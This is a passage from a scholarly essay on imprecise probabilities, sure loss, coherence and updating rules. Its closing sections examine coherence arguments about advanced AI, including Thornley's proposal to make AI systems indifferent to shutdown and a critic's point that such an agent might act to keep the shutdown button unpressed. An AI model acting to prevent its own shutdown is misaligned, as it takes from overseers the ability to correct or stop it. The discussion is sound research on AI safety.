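In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) replace the market with an agent that makes a series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then receives the actual reward. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward.

The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It also limits when the agent may ignore a hypothesis. If an efficiently computable hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent may keep ignoring it only if it has tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

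Suppose that every round offers a choice between a certain 0.5 and nothing. Following the hypothesis "take the 0.5, and expect 0.5" always yields the expected reward, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only finitely often. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must approach at least 0.5. It may still turn down the 0.5 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because these make up a vanishing share of the rounds. The theory therefore rules out a policy of missing sure gains but not any single missed gain, and it does not determine whether someone who meets Elga's two bets only once must take one of them.

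Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such agents learn to value random lotteries at their expected rewards. The exact values come from a long series of comparable lotteries, each of which the agent may accept or decline, and not from an obligation to take either side of a bet. The theory gives no such result for an event that happens only once.

### Losses that a quick check misses

One can also limit the computation that the definition of consistency requires. The standard axioms require a reasoner to accept every gamble that cannot lose and reject every gamble that is certain to lose. These gambles may be hard to identify when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, if the payoffs are polynomials in many variables, deciding whether a given payoff is ever negative is NP-hard, even at degree four.

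In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) therefore limit the harmless gambles a reasoner must accept to those it can recognise as harmless in polynomial time. The rules for scaling and adding gambles are unchanged. The reasoner is consistent if no combination of the gambles it accepts and those it recognises as harmless amounts to a constant loss.

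A common quick check is whether one can write a polynomial as a sum of squares, since a square is never negative. For polynomials of fixed degree, standard optimisation methods run this check in polynomial time. But some polynomials are never negative and are not sums of squares. We can use an example that Theodore Motzkin published in 1967 to build a sure loss that the check misses. Let an outcome be a pair of numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and suppose a reasoner accepts the gamble that pays

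−2 + x²y²(3 − x² − y²).

The second term always lies between 0 and 1, so the gamble loses at least 1 in every outcome. To recognise this by the check, the reasoner would have to write

2 − 3x²y² + x⁴y² + x²y⁴,

possibly with a smaller constant in place of 2, as a sum of squares. The squared expressions could contain only constants and multiples of xy, x²y and xy², because any other term would leave a power that nothing cancels. The x²y² term could then come only from squares of multiples of xy, so its coefficient could not be −3. The reasoner is consistent by the weaker standard while it accepts a certain loss, and anyone who sees that the second term never exceeds 1 can collect.

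Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory has the same structure, except that the quick check uses matrices instead of sums of squares. In their view, entanglement appears when a model passes this check but no classical probability reproduces the model.

Avoiding sure loss under an unlimited check guarantees that at least one probability fits all the reasoner's prices, but a reasoner can pass a quick check even when no probability fits them. In the polynomial example, the reasoner's credal set is empty because the gamble it accepts has an expectation of −1 or less under every probability.

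## Conditional beliefs and updating

The bets considered so far stand whatever happens. A reasoner can also agree to a bet that lapses unless some event B occurs. Its conditional lower prevision L(f | B) is the supremum of the prices at which it will now agree to buy the gamble f on those terms. If B also stands for a ticket that pays 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, this called-off purchase at a price μ pays

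B(f − μ),

which is f − μ if B occurs and 0 if it does not.

The reasoner agrees to such a price today but may adopt a different one tomorrow, after learning that B has occurred. Walley connects the two prices through his updating principle. In Miranda's summary, a reasoner is disposed to accept f after learning only B exactly when it now accepts the called-off version of f. The principle is a further assumption, since a reasoner with coherent called-off prices today could still change its mind tomorrow.

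### The generalised Bayes rule

A called-off purchase is itself a gamble, so a reasoner that has priced every gamble has already priced this one. With finitely many outcomes, its conditional and unconditional prices are coherent together only if they satisfy the generalised Bayes rule:

L( B[f − L(f | B)] ) = 0.

If the left-hand side were positive, the reasoner would still want the called-off purchase at a slightly higher price, so L(f | B) would be too low. If it were negative, the unconditional price would be too low for a gamble the reasoner has already agreed to take.

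When B has a positive lower probability, exactly one conditional price satisfies the rule. For each probability p in the credal set, the expectation of B(f − μ) is

p(B) [E(f | B) − μ].

The lowest of these values is zero when μ is the lowest conditional expectation in the set. The reasoner can therefore update every probability in the set by Bayes' rule and take the lowest resulting expectation.

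Jack, for example, would pay up to 5,000 euros for his first prize (10,000 on green, 5,000 on red) and up to 4,000 for his second (5,000 on red, 9,000 on black). Now suppose each purchase is cancelled if the ball is green. His credal set includes an urn that is half green and half black, where any ball that is not green must be black, so his price for the first prize falls to 0. It also includes an urn with two green balls and eight red, so his price for the second prize rises only to 5,000. If he were still willing to pay 5,000 for the first prize, he would be treating a ball that is not green as certain to be red.

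If B has a lower probability of 0 but a positive upper probability, the rule allows a range of prices. *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces* (Miranda, 2008) identifies the lowest and highest coherent prices. The lowest, the natural extension, is the smallest payoff of f on B. The highest, the regular extension, comes from updating only those probabilities that give B a positive chance. In the earlier example of two linked coin tosses, the reasoner that ended with a probability of exactly 1/2 used the regular extension, and the one that ended with prices of 0 and 1 used the natural extension.

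### Four standards instead of two

A package of called-off bets pays 0 in any outcome where all of them lapse. Avoiding sure loss and coherence each have two versions, depending on whether such an outcome counts as avoiding a loss. Avoiding sure loss concerns sums g₁ + … + gₙ, where each gᵢ is the net result of a called-off purchase at its stated price, in any positive size. Coherence also subtracts the result g₀ of one further bet. With finitely many outcomes, each version requires the highest value of the resulting total to be at least 0.

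| | Highest value over all outcomes | Highest value over outcomes where at least one bet is in force |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ + … + gₙ | Avoiding uniform sure loss | Avoiding partial loss |
| g₁ + … + gₙ − g₀ | Weak coherence | Coherence |

The name "avoiding partial loss" is slightly misleading, because this standard forbids only packages that lose in every outcome where a bet is in force. Miranda and Zaffalon (2009) show in *Natural extension as a limit of regular extensions* that coherence implies the other three standards. Weak coherence and avoiding partial loss each imply avoiding uniform sure loss, but neither implies the other. Unconditional bets are always in force, so the two columns are the same for them. With exact conditional prices for every gamble, the two rows are the same, as they were for unconditional fair prices.

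An example that Miranda takes from Walley separates the columns. We can restate it with two players, Cora and Dan, who each pick red, blue or nothing. The reasoner is certain that if Cora picks a colour, Dan picks the same one. It is also certain that if Dan picks a colour, Cora picks the other one. If either picks nothing, it is certain that the other does too. An opponent sells it four called-off tickets at a price of 1 each:

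- Dan picks red, if Cora picks red;
- Dan picks blue, if Cora picks blue;
- Cora picks blue, if Dan picks red;
- Cora picks red, if Dan picks blue.

| | Dan: red | Dan: blue | Dan: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: red | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cora: blue | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cora: nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The reasoner loses 1 to the opponent if either player picks a colour. If neither does, all four tickets lapse and nobody gains or loses anything. The reasoner's prices are weakly coherent because they are compatible with certainty that both players will pick nothing. Given that certainty, the probability that Cora picks red is 0, so Bayes' rule does not determine the probabilities conditional on her picking red.

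Miranda shows that, with finitely many outcomes, all such differences come from conditioning on events of probability zero. If weakly coherent prices fail to avoid partial loss, the bets that cause the loss apply only in outcomes with an upper probability of 0. If they avoid partial loss but are still incoherent, some event involved has a lower probability of 0, although its upper probability may be positive. Weak coherence guarantees coherence when some set of unconditional prices fits all the conditional ones and gives every conditioning event a positive lower probability.

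Miranda also gives an example of prices that are weakly coherent and avoid partial loss but are not coherent. In terms of Cora and Dan, the reasoner is now certain that:

- if Cora picks red, Dan picks red;
- if Dan picks red, Cora picks blue;
- if Cora picks blue, Dan picks nothing.

It also rules out red for Dan if Cora picks nothing, but has no opinion about Cora's pick if Dan picks blue or nothing. It therefore pays nothing for a fourth ticket, which pays 1 if Cora does not pick red and lapses unless Dan picks nothing. In each cell below, the first number is the total result of buying the first three tickets at 0.99 each, and the second is the result of buying the fourth at 0.99.

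| | Dan: red | Dan: blue | Dan: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: red | −0.98 / 0 | −0.99 / 0 | −0.99 / −0.99 |
| Cora: blue | −0.98 / 0 | −0.99 / 0 | +0.01 / +0.01 |
| Cora: nothing | −0.99 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +0.01 |

The fourth ticket is never worse than the package of three, which the reasoner accepts, so it should pay 0.99 for the fourth ticket as well. The reason lies in how it compares outcomes, written here with Cora's pick first. It considers red–nothing negligible compared with red–red, red–red negligible compared with blue–red, and blue–red negligible compared with blue–nothing. So if Dan picks nothing, Cora is far more likely to have picked blue than red. The reasoner has not drawn this conclusion. In the first example, the same kind of comparison formed a cycle, from red–red through red–blue, blue–blue and blue–red back to red–red. The two examples match the earlier contrast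 between preferences that form a cycle and preferences that are merely not transitive.

### Rules that lead to a sure loss

The generalised Bayes rule has rivals. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare it with two of them on an old puzzle about three prisoners, here called Adam, Bruno and Carl. The authorities have pardoned one of them at random and will execute the other two. Adam asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard, who never lies, names Bruno. If Carl has the pardon, the guard had to name Bruno. If Adam has it, the guard could have named either man, and nobody knows the probability δ that he would name Bruno. By the ordinary Bayes rule, Adam's chance is then

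(δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ).

As δ increases from 0 to 1, this chance rises from 0 to 1/2, and the generalised Bayes rule gives these two endpoints as the prices. If the guard had no preference between the two names, Adam's chance would still be 1/3.

Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, finds an event's upper probability by dividing the highest probability of the event and the evidence together by the highest probability of the evidence. For Adam's pardon this gives (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. His execution also has upper probability 1/2, so his probability of pardon is exactly 1/2. The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, finds an event's lower probability by dividing the corresponding lowest probabilities. This gives 0/(1/3) = 0 for Adam's pardon and (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 for his execution, so his probability of pardon is exactly 0. Each rule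 gives the same result if the guard names Carl instead.

Before the guard speaks, the fair price of a ticket on Adam's pardon is 1/3. Suppose a reasoner sells a ticket at that price and also buys called-off tickets at the prices given by Dempster's rule.

| | Adam pardoned, guard names Bruno | Adam pardoned, guard names Carl | Bruno pardoned | Carl pardoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on Adam, sold at 1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
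| Ticket on Adam if guard names Bruno, bought at 1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Ticket on Adam if guard names Carl, bought at 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Under the geometric rule, the reasoner buys the ticket for 1/3 and later sells it for nothing, and so loses 1/3 in every case. If the reasoner adopts the new prices only after the guard speaks, an opponent who knows the rule in advance can make the same profit by trading once before the guard speaks and once after.

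Each rule gives Adam a chance that could be right after one of the names, but not after both. If the guard names Bruno whenever he can, Adam's chance is 1/2 after "Bruno" but 0 after "Carl". Dempster's rule treats the guard as favouring whichever name he gives, but he cannot favour both. The geometric rule makes the opposite mistake by treating him as avoiding whichever name he gives.

Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule cannot lead to this kind of loss. Some probability in the credal set gives an event its lowest value. That value is an average of the event's updated probabilities over all the reports, so at least one of them is no higher than the average. The updated buying prices therefore cannot all exceed the original selling price, or even the buying price.

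The proof also rules out contraction, where the interval between the buying and selling prices narrows whatever the reasoner learns. In an election poll with missing answers, invented by Gong and Meng, support for one candidate lies between 30 and 70 per cent. When the reasoner learns a voter's party, the geometric rule narrows this range to 33 to 67 per cent for either party. Buying the called-off tickets for both parties then amounts to buying an ordinary ticket on the candidate at 1/3, although the reasoner said it would pay only 0.3. These prices are incoherent, but no opponent can guarantee a profit from them, because they are all compatible with 50 per cent support in both parties.

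Gong and Meng find a related sure loss behind Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better in every group of patients but worse overall. Suppose a treatment cures 90 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones, while the alternative cures 80 and 20 per cent. If nine in ten patients given the treatment have severe cases and nine in ten given the alternative have mild ones, the overall cure rates are 36 and 74 per cent. Suppose someone applies these rates to a new patient and holds a ticket that pays 1 if the patient would recover under the treatment. They would pay up to 0.38 to exchange it for the same ticket on the alternative. On learning whether the case is mild or severe, they would pay up to 0.10 to change back. They then hold the original ticket and have lost up to 0.48. The overall rates should not be compared, because they describe different mixtures of patients.

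Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, objects to Gong and Meng's conclusion that users of imprecise probabilities must accept "intrinsic contradictions". He argues that if we treat avoiding sure loss as a basic principle, we should use Dempster's rule and the geometric rule only where they are guaranteed to satisfy it. This answers the charge of contradiction for anyone who interprets the numbers as prices. Gong and Meng also allow the intervals to be read as estimates of an unknown probability. Two valid estimates from the same data need not overlap, so an apparent sure loss may then do no harm.

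### Dilation

The generalised Bayes rule can also widen the probability interval for an event whatever the reasoner learns, an effect called dilation. In an example Gong and Meng borrow from the statistician Andrew Gelman, someone tosses a fair coin and the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler. A witness then reports whether the results "match" (heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler).

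Suppose the toss and the fight are independent and the boxer wins with probability π. A match then has probability 1/2 for every π. The probability of heads is π after a match and 1 − π after a mismatch. Because the reasoner knows nothing about π, its buying and selling prices for a ticket on heads, which were both 1/2, become 0 and 1 after either report. Gong and Meng's version assumes nothing about how the toss and the fight are related, and gives the same intervals.

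These prices are coherent, but they can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose someone will offer the reasoner a ticket on heads at 0.4. Without the report, buying the ticket has an expected gain of 0.1 under every probability in the credal set. After either report, a maximin reasoner refuses the ticket, because heads may now be impossible. A reasoner that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the witness.

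A maximin reasoner that does not look ahead can lose for certain. It buys the ticket at 0.49, hears the report and then sells the ticket for 0.01, because the lowest expected value of keeping it is now 0. The earlier proof that maximin avoids sure loss assumed that the reasoner's opinion stayed the same. Under Walley's rule for preferences, the reasoner is not committed to selling the ticket for less than 1, so its prices alone do not produce the loss.

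Wheeler attributes dilation to the mistaken assumption that two events are independent. The toss and the fight may be independent, but heads and a match are independent only if π is exactly 1/2. If the boxer is the favourite, a match is evidence for heads, and if the wrestler is, it is evidence for tails. The reasoner does not know who the favourite is, so after learning of a match it no longer knows what to think about the coin. Wheeler would keep the generalised Bayes rule and choose a suitable decision rule, since under some decision rules free information never makes a reasoner worse off in expectation. He concedes that no single decision rule is clearly best. Gong and Meng also think that dilation matters less for prices than for estimates, because a wider price interval only makes the reasoner decline some bets.

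A reasoner that stays out of bets may also never learn enough to start betting again. If its buying price for an event starts at 0 and its selling price at 1, the generalised Bayes rule keeps them there after any evidence with a positive lower probability, because some probabilities in the credal set give the event an updated chance arbitrarily close to 0 and others a chance arbitrarily close to 1. Dempster's rule can move these prices. In Gong and Meng's version of the fight, it gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2 after either report. But the called-off prices then commit the reasoner to paying up to 1/2 for a bet on the boxer before any report, when its stated buying price was 0. Gong and Meng conclude that none of the three rules both avoids sure loss and can learn from complete ignorance.

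### Infinitely many possible reports

Gong and Meng's proof relies on averaging over the possible reports, which can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines prints a whole number. The first machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The reasoner thinks the second machine favours no number, and so gives each number a probability of 0. A finitely additive probability allows this, even though the machine is certain to print a number.

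Whatever number appears, the reasoner will be certain that the first machine printed it. Today the reasoner's fair price for a ticket on the first machine is 1/2, but the called-off price is 1 for every number. An opponent buys the ticket from the reasoner for 1/2 and, for each number, sells the reasoner a called-off ticket for 1. Only the called-off ticket for the number that appears takes effect, and the reasoner loses 1/2 whichever machine was used.

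The opponent needs infinitely many called-off tickets to guarantee this. Miranda and Zaffalon explain in *Conglomerable coherence* that Williams allows only finite combinations, so on his theory the reasoner has not accepted a sure loss. Walley also allows infinite combinations of this kind. He requires conglomerability, which means that a reasoner must accept a gamble unconditionally if it accepts the gamble conditional on each event in a partition. When the partition has finitely many events, this follows from the addition axiom, and the two theories agree.

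Miranda and Zaffalon report an argument for requiring conglomerability, as Walley does, whenever the reasoner will use its called-off prices as its actual prices after learning. Without conglomerability, its present and future behaviour can conflict. In the example, the opponent can then profit with only two trades, buying the ticket for 1/2 today and selling it back for almost 1 once the number is known.

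## Coherence arguments about advanced AI

Exploitation arguments usually conclude that a rational reasoner should obey some rule. Since the late 2000s, several writers on AI safety have turned them into predictions. They expect capable AI systems to maximise expected utility, because deciding any other way would leave the systems open to exploitation. An expected utility maximiser gives each outcome an exact probability and a number for how desirable it is, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted total. Such a system avoids sure loss, is coherent in Walley's sense, and has equal buying and selling prices. The prediction includes all three constraints, but the arguments for it do not support them equally.

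### From vulnerability to expected utility

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them, including a drive to approximate rational economic behaviour. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he counted a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can use up its resources by driving in circles. Other agents also have an incentive to look for such faults and use them to take money from the system.

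Omohundro argued that this outside pressure is limited, because markets and natural selection act only on faults that competitors are currently exploiting. But he expected a self-improving AI to consider every possible vulnerability in its design and remove each one unless the repair would take too many resources.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, reached a similar conclusion through a series of small examples. He called the fault they share a "dominated strategy", meaning one that does strictly worse than some other available strategy. The term covers both sure losses and missed sure gains. He described the examples as intuitive reasons to expect a theorem, not as proofs, and granted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. Part of his claim about AI is that a powerful system will look like an expected utility maximiser to people who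 cannot see it defeating its own aims.

For any particular constraint, the prediction needs four premises:

1. A system that breaks the constraint is open to some set of trades that loses for certain.
2. Someone exists who wants to offer those trades and can find them.
3. The system would accept every one of the trades.
4. Training, or the system's own efforts at self-correction, would respond to the loss by making the system obey the constraint.

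Mathematics can settle the first premise, but the other three depend on the system and its surroundings.

### Exploiters, acceptance and repair

We have to know what a system values before we can tell whether it faces a certain loss. A traveller who flies out and then flies home has paid to end up where she started, but AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* observes that she has no reason to think the airline has exploited her. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may value having a banana at one time and a carrot at another. Since some utility function fits any behaviour, the prediction has content only if we can limit what the system might want. With prices for bets, we usually do this by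 assuming that the system wants more of whatever the bets pay.

Bales also doubts that exploiters would be common. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. Someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a fault in how a system trades it. Exploiters can also use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against a perfectly consistent victim. Some faults do damage without an exploiter, as when the driver goes in circles or a firm that relies on Value-at-Risk assembles a losing portfolio by itself.

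Company boards offer some evidence that groups can survive competition even if their preferences may be circular. Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular. Many boards in very competitive markets vote this way, so either few people exploit the fault or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen decisions, much as a reasoner can by keeping a record of its bets.

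The weakest premise is the last, that the loss leads a system to obey the coherence requirements. Bales accepts that developers, competition between systems, and AI tools used to build better AI will make systems more competent. But the same effort could go into something more useful than coherence, such as a better understanding of the stock market. A system that designs its own successor may also prefer not to fix its inconsistency. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a consistent successor would prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to be worse off.

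A system can also stop losing money without satisfying the constraint. If training lowers the price of each of the earlier pair tickets from 0.7 to 0.6, the sure loss and the pressure from exploiters disappear, but the prices are still incoherent. Or the system could learn to stop betting.

Bales therefore expects only some pressure on a system to approximate an expected utility maximiser, mainly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

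### Three constraints on belief

Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. You offer this person 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for one apple now. The person values the offer at

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples,

so they accept, and lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

This is a sure loss, the case where exploitation arguments are strongest. If a system's buying prices fail to avoid sure loss, a losing set of trades exists by definition, and anyone who knows the prices can search for it with a linear program. It is hard to believe that a capable system would overlook that both sides of the coin pay the same, as the system in the coin example must, but a losing combination of hundreds of tickets is much easier to overlook. For a system that posts prices and trades at them automatically, all four premises are plausible,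 at least for the questions on which people trade.

In Yudkowsky's next example, someone's probabilities for three outcomes, which together cover every possibility, add up to only 0.9. You offer them 1.1 apples, whichever outcome occurs, in exchange for one apple. By their probabilities the offer is worth 0.99 apples, so they refuse it and miss a certain gain of 0.1 apples.

Both people follow dominated strategies, but only the first incurs a sure loss. In Walley's terms, the first person prices a guaranteed 0.8 at 1.04, which is above its highest reward. The second prices a guaranteed 1.1 at 0.99, which is below its lowest reward and therefore incoherent, but avoids sure loss. No set of trades can force a loss on the second person, so the first premise is false for coherence. An argument that a capable system will draw every consequence of its own prices must therefore rest on something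 other than the threat of exploitation.

The example also doesn't show that lower probabilities adding up to 0.9 are incoherent. A coherent reasoner might pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on each of the three outcomes and still pay up to 1.1 for a guaranteed 1.1. The person in the example makes the mistake of pricing the whole offer as the sum of its parts.

Yudkowsky uses the classical Dutch book, in which buying and selling prices are equal. He asks the reader to imagine a market-maker who buys and sells any number of tickets at one price, but notes that this would be unwise in real life because people who know more than the market-maker will choose the side of the bet that favors them.

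Suppose a system thinks rain has a probability of exactly 0.5. One in five of its customers already knows whether it will rain, and the rest buy or sell tickets on rain at random. Out of ten typical customers, five buy a ticket. One of these five knows that it will rain, and on average two of the other four also win. The tickets that the system sells therefore pay out 60 per cent of the time, so it has to charge more than 0.6 to make a profit. By the same reasoning, it should pay less than 0.4 for the tickets it buys. This gap is not evidence of imprecision, since the system's belief is exact, but a system under pressure from better-informed traders should learn to keep its buying and selling prices apart.

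Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved. By this theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated only if it maximises expected utility under some probability. But the theorem concerns one policy for one problem, and different problems may require different probabilities. Suppose Elga's reasoner, whose probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, uses the maximin rule. It refuses Bet A when offered only that bet, as if H had a probability of at least 0.6, and refuses Bet B when offered only that one, as if the probability were at most 0.4. If it expects both offers, it accepts both, as if the probability were between 0.4 and 0.6. Each choice is undominated, but no single probability fits all three.

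Arguments from exploitation therefore give little support to exact probabilities, and the disagreement about them continues on other grounds. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we should always be able to say that one outcome is more likely than, less likely than or exactly as likely as another, and he argues against precise Bayesianism. He thinks the answer could matter greatly to anyone who cares about the distant future, because we may have no idea whether our actions make it better or worse on balance.

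In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. One reason the friend might give for so many decimals is that anyone with less exact beliefs is liable to be money-pumped. If this justified precision, it would justify the eighth decimal too. But smaller imprecision means a smaller missed gain. A reasoner whose buying and selling prices differ by 0.001 can miss a guaranteed gain of at most 0.001 on each pair of opposite tickets. Once the resources needed to work out the next decimal are worth more than that, a system that economizes on resources should stop.

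### An AI theory built on sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of AI agents, called infra-Bayesianism, that does not use exact probabilities. An agent is usually much smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold an exact hypothesis about everything the environment might do. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some aspects of the environment and leave others open, using a set of probabilities to represent the open aspects. The agent chooses the policy with the highest minimum expected reward over the set, as under maximin.

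The main innovation is how the agent updates. In the earlier example, a maximin reasoner would buy the ticket on heads at 0.4 before the witness reports whether the coin toss and the fight match, but would refuse it afterwards. If the boxer wins with probability π, the expected gain after a match is π − 0.4, which could be as low as −0.4.

An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps track of what it expected to gain if the witness had reported a mismatch. Each report has a probability of 1/2. If the agent planned to buy in both cases, the two parts of its expected gain are

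½(π − 0.4) after a match and ½(0.6 − π) after a mismatch.

If the agent buys the ticket after a match, the total is 0.1 for every π. If it refuses, only the mismatch part remains, which could be as low as −0.2. The agent therefore buys the ticket as planned and has no reason to pay to avoid hearing the witness.

Such an agent misses no sure gain as long as it plans for every offer, for the same reason that a forward-looking maximin reasoner misses none. The drawback is that its state after an update depends on rewards in situations that did not occur, so we can no longer separate what it believes from what it wants. Still, the theory gives a detailed design for a capable agent that never settles on one probability.

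### Incomplete preferences

The same dispute is more developed for preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It plays much the same role for preferences as precision does for prices.

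Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for their prediction. He found none stating that an agent must pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

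Several readers objected that theorems about exploitation obviously exist. One reader proved that an agent has no circular preferences if nobody can money-pump it and it can name a price for switching between any two situations. But an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences, so the proof doesn't answer Thornley's point.

An agent violates completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning it is undecided between two options rather than indifferent. In his example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

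Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that works on such gaps. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and one dollar and knows which two trades are coming.

| | Agent gives up | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | Egg and one dollar | Album |
| Second trade | Album | Egg |
| Overall | One dollar | Nothing |

The agent may accept the first trade because it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It may then accept the second because it does not prefer the album to the egg, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

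The same pump works on a coherent reasoner that buys a ticket on rain at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6. The reasoner may buy the ticket at 0.59 and sell it at 0.41, losing 0.18 whether or not it rains. This doesn't contradict the result that coherence rules out sure loss, because the reasoner was not committed to either trade.

Thornley proposes that an agent can block the pump by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that gave up the egg and the dollar would keep the album rather than end up with the egg alone. The reasoner with the rain ticket would refuse to sell it for less than it paid, unless it had some new reason to.

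The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent foresees its choices and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. But by transitivity C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned A down.

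The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects this policy. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. By the second trade, the dollar is gone, so the agent has no reason to refuse the egg. The two trades together are irrational, so if the second is not irrational, the first must be. Gustafsson infers that a rational agent must never begin such a sequence, and uses this requirement to build a stronger pump in which the agent's preferences force every step.

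Thornley replies that he is discussing what advanced systems will do, not what rationality requires. A system with a good memory could easily follow the policy, and would have reason to, because the policy protects it from exploitation. Gustafsson answers that complete preferences would protect it equally well. I think Thornley is right that the threat of exploitation is not enough to predict complete preferences, since a system has at least two ways to avoid being exploited. But his argument doesn't show that training would lead to his policy rather than to complete preferences.

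Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling how AI systems behave, but he finds that the one for continuity fails. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01 per cent or any smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no certain loss, though its choices may look like bad judgement.

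### Can incomplete preferences last?

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. He saw nothing wrong with this agent, but later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) claim that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

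An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers can miss out on gains. Suppose it holds the egg and can exchange it for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg and a dollar. It will refuse the album, because it does not prefer the album to the egg, and so miss the dollar. Thornley's policy does not prevent this by itself, because it applies only to options that the agent has already turned down.

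*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) offers a rule that covers both cases. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain by choice. Under the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. At each step, it sets aside any plan that is worse than another it could still follow. It may choose any remaining plan that was not already worse than another of them at an earlier step. In the example with the extra dollar, the agent starts by setting aside the plan to keep the egg, because ending up with the egg and a dollar is better, but it may still choose the album.

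Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences who follow this rule are opportunistic, even when they are uncertain what will happen. An agent can therefore lack a complete ranking of outcomes without pursuing dominated strategies. The proofs assume exact probabilities, so they do not cover agents with imprecise beliefs.

Such an agent might also gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a worry known as trammelling. Petersen argues that this does not happen if the agent knows its possible choices in advance. If unexpected options appear, the agent may lose some of its freedom to choose either way, but never all of it. For example, an agent that can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but never an egg against an album, will always have at least one egg and one album that it may choose between freely.

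Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down. The idea is that an agent with no preference about whether someone presses the shutdown button will not spend resources to prevent or cause it. One critic of Petersen's article replied that the agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. If it chooses a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might act to keep things that way. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but we can't infer that it prefers hay. This is a fair point about preferences, but whether people can shut the system down depends on what it does.

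### Competition, better exploiters and cheap consistency

Defenders of the original prediction can reply that missed gains, like losses, put a system at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two trading systems start with the same amount of money and reinvest their profits, and one earns 1 per cent more than the other every day, whatever happens. After a hundred days, it will have 2.7 times as much money as the other. Nobody has taken anything from the slower system, but investors will probably abandon it. On this view, the incoherent reasoner that pays 0.58 for a payout available at 0.50 is at a disadvantage even though no one can exploit it.

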